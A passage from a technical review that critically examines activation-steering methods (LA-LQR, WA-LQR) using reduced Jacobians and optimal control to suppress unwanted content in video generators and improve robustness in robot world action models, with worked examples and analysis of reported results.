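From right to left, P_sᵀ turns a change in the 64 numbers into a change in the full activation, A_s carries that change through the layer, and P_{s+1} keeps the part along the next layer's 64 directions. Automatic differentiation can compute a Jacobian-vector product for one direction at a time, so 64 of them give the whole 64×64 matrix without storing A_s. By default, Hong and colleagues instead pass the next layer's directions backwards, which gives the matrix row by row. A backward pass can also give the derivatives with respect to the text input, which LA-LQR needs because it steers through the text.

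In the main experiments, the control is a vector of 5,120 numbers that LA-LQR adds to the embedding of every text token. Each layer receives these embeddings through cross-attention. The setpoint and the Riccati recursion work as in A-LQR, except that a matrix describing how the text affects the compressed state replaces the identity matrix. Steering the video tokens directly also produced the concept, but was more prone to oversteering and visual artefacts.

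In the equations for the steered network, each layer inherits the text changes that steering made at earlier layers, but the linear model seems to leave this out. After a push of 0.1 at each of three layers, the text input to the third layer has moved by 0.3, while the linear model includes only 0.1. If the code follows these equations, the pushes accumulate like the integral term of a PID controller, which could cause overshoot. Including the accumulated text change in the state would fix the omission.

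The method needs less memory for the Jacobians, but it also has to store the bases. For Wan, each basis takes about 11 GB in 16-bit numbers, so the 12 bases, one for each combination of layer group and pass, take about 135 GB. Hong and colleagues list storage as a limitation. But the controller uses the compressed state only to measure one feature strength, so one could multiply P_sᵀ by the feature direction in advance and store just one full-length vector per layer and pass, which would take about 28 GB in total.

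### What the projection leaves out

Any deviation splits into a part inside the 64-dimensional subspace and a part δz_s^⊥ perpendicular to it. Without steering, and to first order, the compressed deviation obeys

$$\delta c_{s+1} = P_{s+1}A_sP_s^\top\,\delta c_s + P_{s+1}A_s\,\delta z_s^\perp.$$

LA-LQR's linear model keeps the first term and drops the second, which is the change in the activations that lies outside the subspace at one layer and enters it at the next.

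For a small example, take a state of two numbers, keep only the first, and let every layer have the Jacobian

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = (1,\;0), \qquad PAP^\top = 1.$$

The reduced model predicts that the first number never changes. With a starting deviation of (1, 0), the truth is different:

| Layers passed | True deviation | Prediction for the first number |
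|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.4) | 1 |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.8) | 1 |
| 3 | (1.6, 1.28) | 1 |

The prediction is exact for one layer because the deviation starts inside the subspace. That layer moves some of the deviation into the discarded second number, which then affects the first. A test that applies a push within the subspace and measures the result one layer later can't detect this error. As with the unmeasured directions in A-LQR, feedback can correct this motion only after it re-enters the subspace.

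Hong and colleagues don't report an estimate of ξ_s, their theorem's upper limit on the effects of the discarded part. One Jacobian-vector product per layer would give its first-order size for any given prompt.

They report that, for the example of pornography, the 64 directions capture a large portion of the squared length of the contrast differences at most layers and passes. However, they measured this on the same differences they used to build the basis. Each basis summarises at most 280 differences (20 prompt pairs across up to 14 layers per group), so new prompt pairs would be a better test.

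Even a basis that captures the feature perfectly can give wrong predictions. In the example, if the first number is the feature, the projection keeps all of it, but the reduced model still fails. The basis also needs the directions that affect the feature later. The backward passes already compute the direction that affects the next layer's feature strength, so adding it to the basis would take little extra computation.

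### Whether the reduced Jacobians transfer

Hong and colleagues computed the reduced Jacobians for 20 prompts at layers 5, 25 and 35. For each of the 190 pairs of prompts, they divided the norm of the difference between the two matrices by the matrices' average norm. This ratio is close to the average error from using one prompt's Jacobian to predict the effects of small random pushes on another prompt's activations, unlike the alignment score for language models. They plot the ratios without stating values and describe them as significantly smaller than those for random matrices.

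Random matrices are a weak baseline here because the residual connection can make the Jacobians for two prompts look similar even when the effects of the layer's branches are unrelated. All three layers share a basis with the next layer, so each reduced Jacobian is the 64×64 identity plus the effect of the layer's branches. If the branch parts of two Jacobians had half the norm of the identity and nothing in common, the measure would be about 0.63, compared with about 1.41 for two unrelated random matrices of equal norm. Subtracting the identity before comparing would remove this effect.

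The comparison also covers only derivatives. The paper doesn't test whether a reduced Jacobian predicts the effect of activation changes as large as those used in steering.

### Safety and video quality

For the safety tests, Hong and colleagues used five categories of harmful prompts from each of two benchmarks, and GPT-4o judged whether each video contained the unwanted content. They compared LA-LQR with three other methods: SAFREE, which removes toxic directions from the text embeddings; a weight-editing method, which builds the contrast vectors into the model; and a text-steering method, which uses a language model to select which tokens to steer. To measure how much steering changed the video, they had GPT-4o describe the steered and unsteered versions and computed the similarity of the descriptions.

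| | Unsteered | SAFREE | Weight editing | Text steering | LA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan, T2VSafetyBench: violations | 36.9% | 26.1% | 36.3% | 31.9% | 14.2% |
| Wan: similarity to unsteered video | – | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5, SafeSora: violations | 31.5% | 28.6% | 32.6% | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5: similarity | – | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The 14.2% is the average of the five published category figures (the paper prints 14.6%). The reduction is large, and in some categories far larger than chance would explain. Pornography on Wan fell from 50% to 9.5%, with about 200 videos per method. Other categories have too few videos to support a conclusion. Dangerous actions on Wan fell from 10.9% to 7.3%, a difference of two videos out of 55. On SafeSora, the margins of error also imply that the methods didn't all run on the same prompts. The racism category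 had about 24 unsteered videos but about 45 for each rival method.

LA-LQR has the lowest average similarity on both models. Hong and colleagues argue that removing harmful content requires larger changes. This is partly right, since a method that did nothing would score highest. But only 10.5% of Wan's unsteered videos in the public-figures category were violations, so most needed no change. LA-LQR's average similarity in that category was still only 0.66, compared with 0.83 for weight editing. Reporting similarity separately for initially harmless videos would show how invasive the steering is.

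The main measure of visual quality, the consistency of the subject's appearance between frames, rose from 0.964 to 0.971 on Wan and from 0.949 to 0.967 on HunyuanVideo. However, this measure can also rise when a video has less movement. In HunyuanVideo's animal-abuse category, consistency rose from 0.951 to 0.975, while the share of videos with large movements fell from 96% to 59%. Most other categories showed no such loss of motion.

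Like the A-LQR tests, these results don't isolate the contribution of the Jacobians, because none of the methods compared has the same text control and live feedback without Jacobians. The controller also had contrast prompts and, on Wan, settings chosen separately for each category. A deployed version would therefore need to know which kind of content to expect or run several controllers at once.

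### Robot models that predict video

The same five researchers applied the idea to robots in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (July 2026). World action models predict future video and the robot's next actions. They often fail when the camera moves, the gripper starts in an unusual position or the image is noisy. The steering method, WA-LQR, pushes activations towards those of clean or successful runs. Like the earlier method, it works in 64 dimensions, but it changes activations instead of text and plans each denoising pass separately.

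To test linearity, Hong and colleagues applied random pushes within the subspace and compared the layer's actual projected output with the linear prediction. The cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths stayed close to 1. But these measures compare whole outputs, which are easier to predict than changes in the output. If a push moves an output of length 100 by 5 in a perpendicular direction, a model that predicts no change has a cosine similarity of 0.999. Hong and colleagues scaled the pushes to the size of the activation but didn't state the factor, so it's hard to judge how demanding the test was. Since the pushes stay within the subspace and pass through only one layer, the test can't detect motion that leaves the subspace and later re-enters it.

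Hong and colleagues also compared the reduced Jacobians of 25 inputs from five tasks, measuring the overlap between the 16 strongest input directions. This adds a check missing from the test for language models, which covered only output directions. Two random sets of 16 directions in 64 dimensions have an expected overlap of 0.25, so only a score well above that would be good evidence of shared directions. They describe the overlap as significant but report no values.

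They measured success on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, and usually computed the steering on one task and applied it to others as well. Their open-loop baseline was ActAdd.

| Model and disturbance | Unsteered | ActAdd | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
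| DiT4DiT, gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Across Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, the success rate rose from about 45% without steering to 59% with ActAdd and 63% with WA-LQR, over about 660 attempts each. Steering clearly helps, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The "up to 41%" improvement in the paper's conclusion matches ActAdd's average gain on image noise in Cosmos-Policy, where WA-LQR gained 32 points.

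WA-LQR has a clearer advantage on LingBot-VA, where ActAdd lowered success from 60% to 50% and WA-LQR left it at about 61%. Feedback seems to prevent harmful oversteering. ActAdd is also very sensitive to its strength. On image noise in Cosmos-Policy, it raised average success to 67% at a strength of 0.1, but only to 33% at 0.15, and at 0.2 the robot failed every time. There is no matching sweep of strengths for WA-LQR, so these figures don't show that WA-LQR is easier to tune.

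### What separability predicts

Before steering, Hong and colleagues tested whether each model's activations distinguish the wanted runs from the unwanted ones. They averaged the activations over tokens and projected them onto the three main directions of the contrast differences. A test in the full space would be uninformative because a flat boundary can separate almost any small sample there. They then fitted a linear classifier and measured its hinge loss, which is 0 when it separates the two sets perfectly with a margin and about 1 when it can't separate them.

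Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT showed clear separation for several disturbances, while LingBot-VA showed little or none. This matches where steering worked. Across tasks and models, a lower hinge loss went with a larger gain.

WA-LQR did not improve LingBot-VA's success rate even when the source and target tasks were the same. In those cases, LingBot-VA succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts with or without WA-LQR, while on Cosmos-Policy WA-LQR raised successes from 35 to 58 of 90. The failure on LingBot-VA therefore may not be due only to its task groups, which the researchers reused from Cosmos-Policy because they found no groups of similar tasks in LingBot-VA.

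Another explanation is harder to rule out. If a disturbance barely affects a model, the activations will be hard to separate and steering will have little damage to repair. LingBot-VA did have less room to improve, since it succeeded on 72% of those same-task attempts before steering, compared with 39% for Cosmos-Policy. Comparing the gain from steering with the success lost to each disturbance would help distinguish the two explanations.

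Separability means that a flat boundary divides two sets of activations at one layer. It is evidence about linear features but not about linear dynamics, because it involves no derivative. Suppose clean inputs have an activation of 1, noisy inputs have an activation of −1, and the next layer cubes its input. The two sets are perfectly separable before and after the layer. But if we push the activation from 1 to −1, the Jacobian at 1 gives a predicted output change of −6, while the true change is −2.

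ActAdd's results fit this reading. ActAdd needs a useful direction but no model of the layers, and its gains were largest on image noise, which Hong and colleagues describe as strongly separable. Evidence for the linear dynamics would have to show that WA-LQR's advantage over a feedback controller without Jacobians is larger where the reduced Jacobian predicts changes more accurately.

Both extensions come from the group that proposed A-LQR, and a search found no replications by other groups. The closest independent work is *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026). It steers OpenVLA, a robot model that turns images and instructions into actions, by adjusting ten neurons related to motion. A PID controller measures the robot's behaviour, such as arm height, and adjusts the neurons at each time step without using Jacobians.

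In simulation, Babu and colleagues found that the success rate under PID control stayed close to the unsteered 71%, while strong fixed steering reduced it to as little as 1.8%. A controller trained by reinforcement learning reached 74% when steering height and 76% when steering speed. The 1.8% comes from an extreme setting, so comparing against it overstates the advantage over well-tuned fixed steering. But the results suggest that WA-LQR's protection against oversteering may come mostly from feedback, and that a controller without Jacobians might provide it too.
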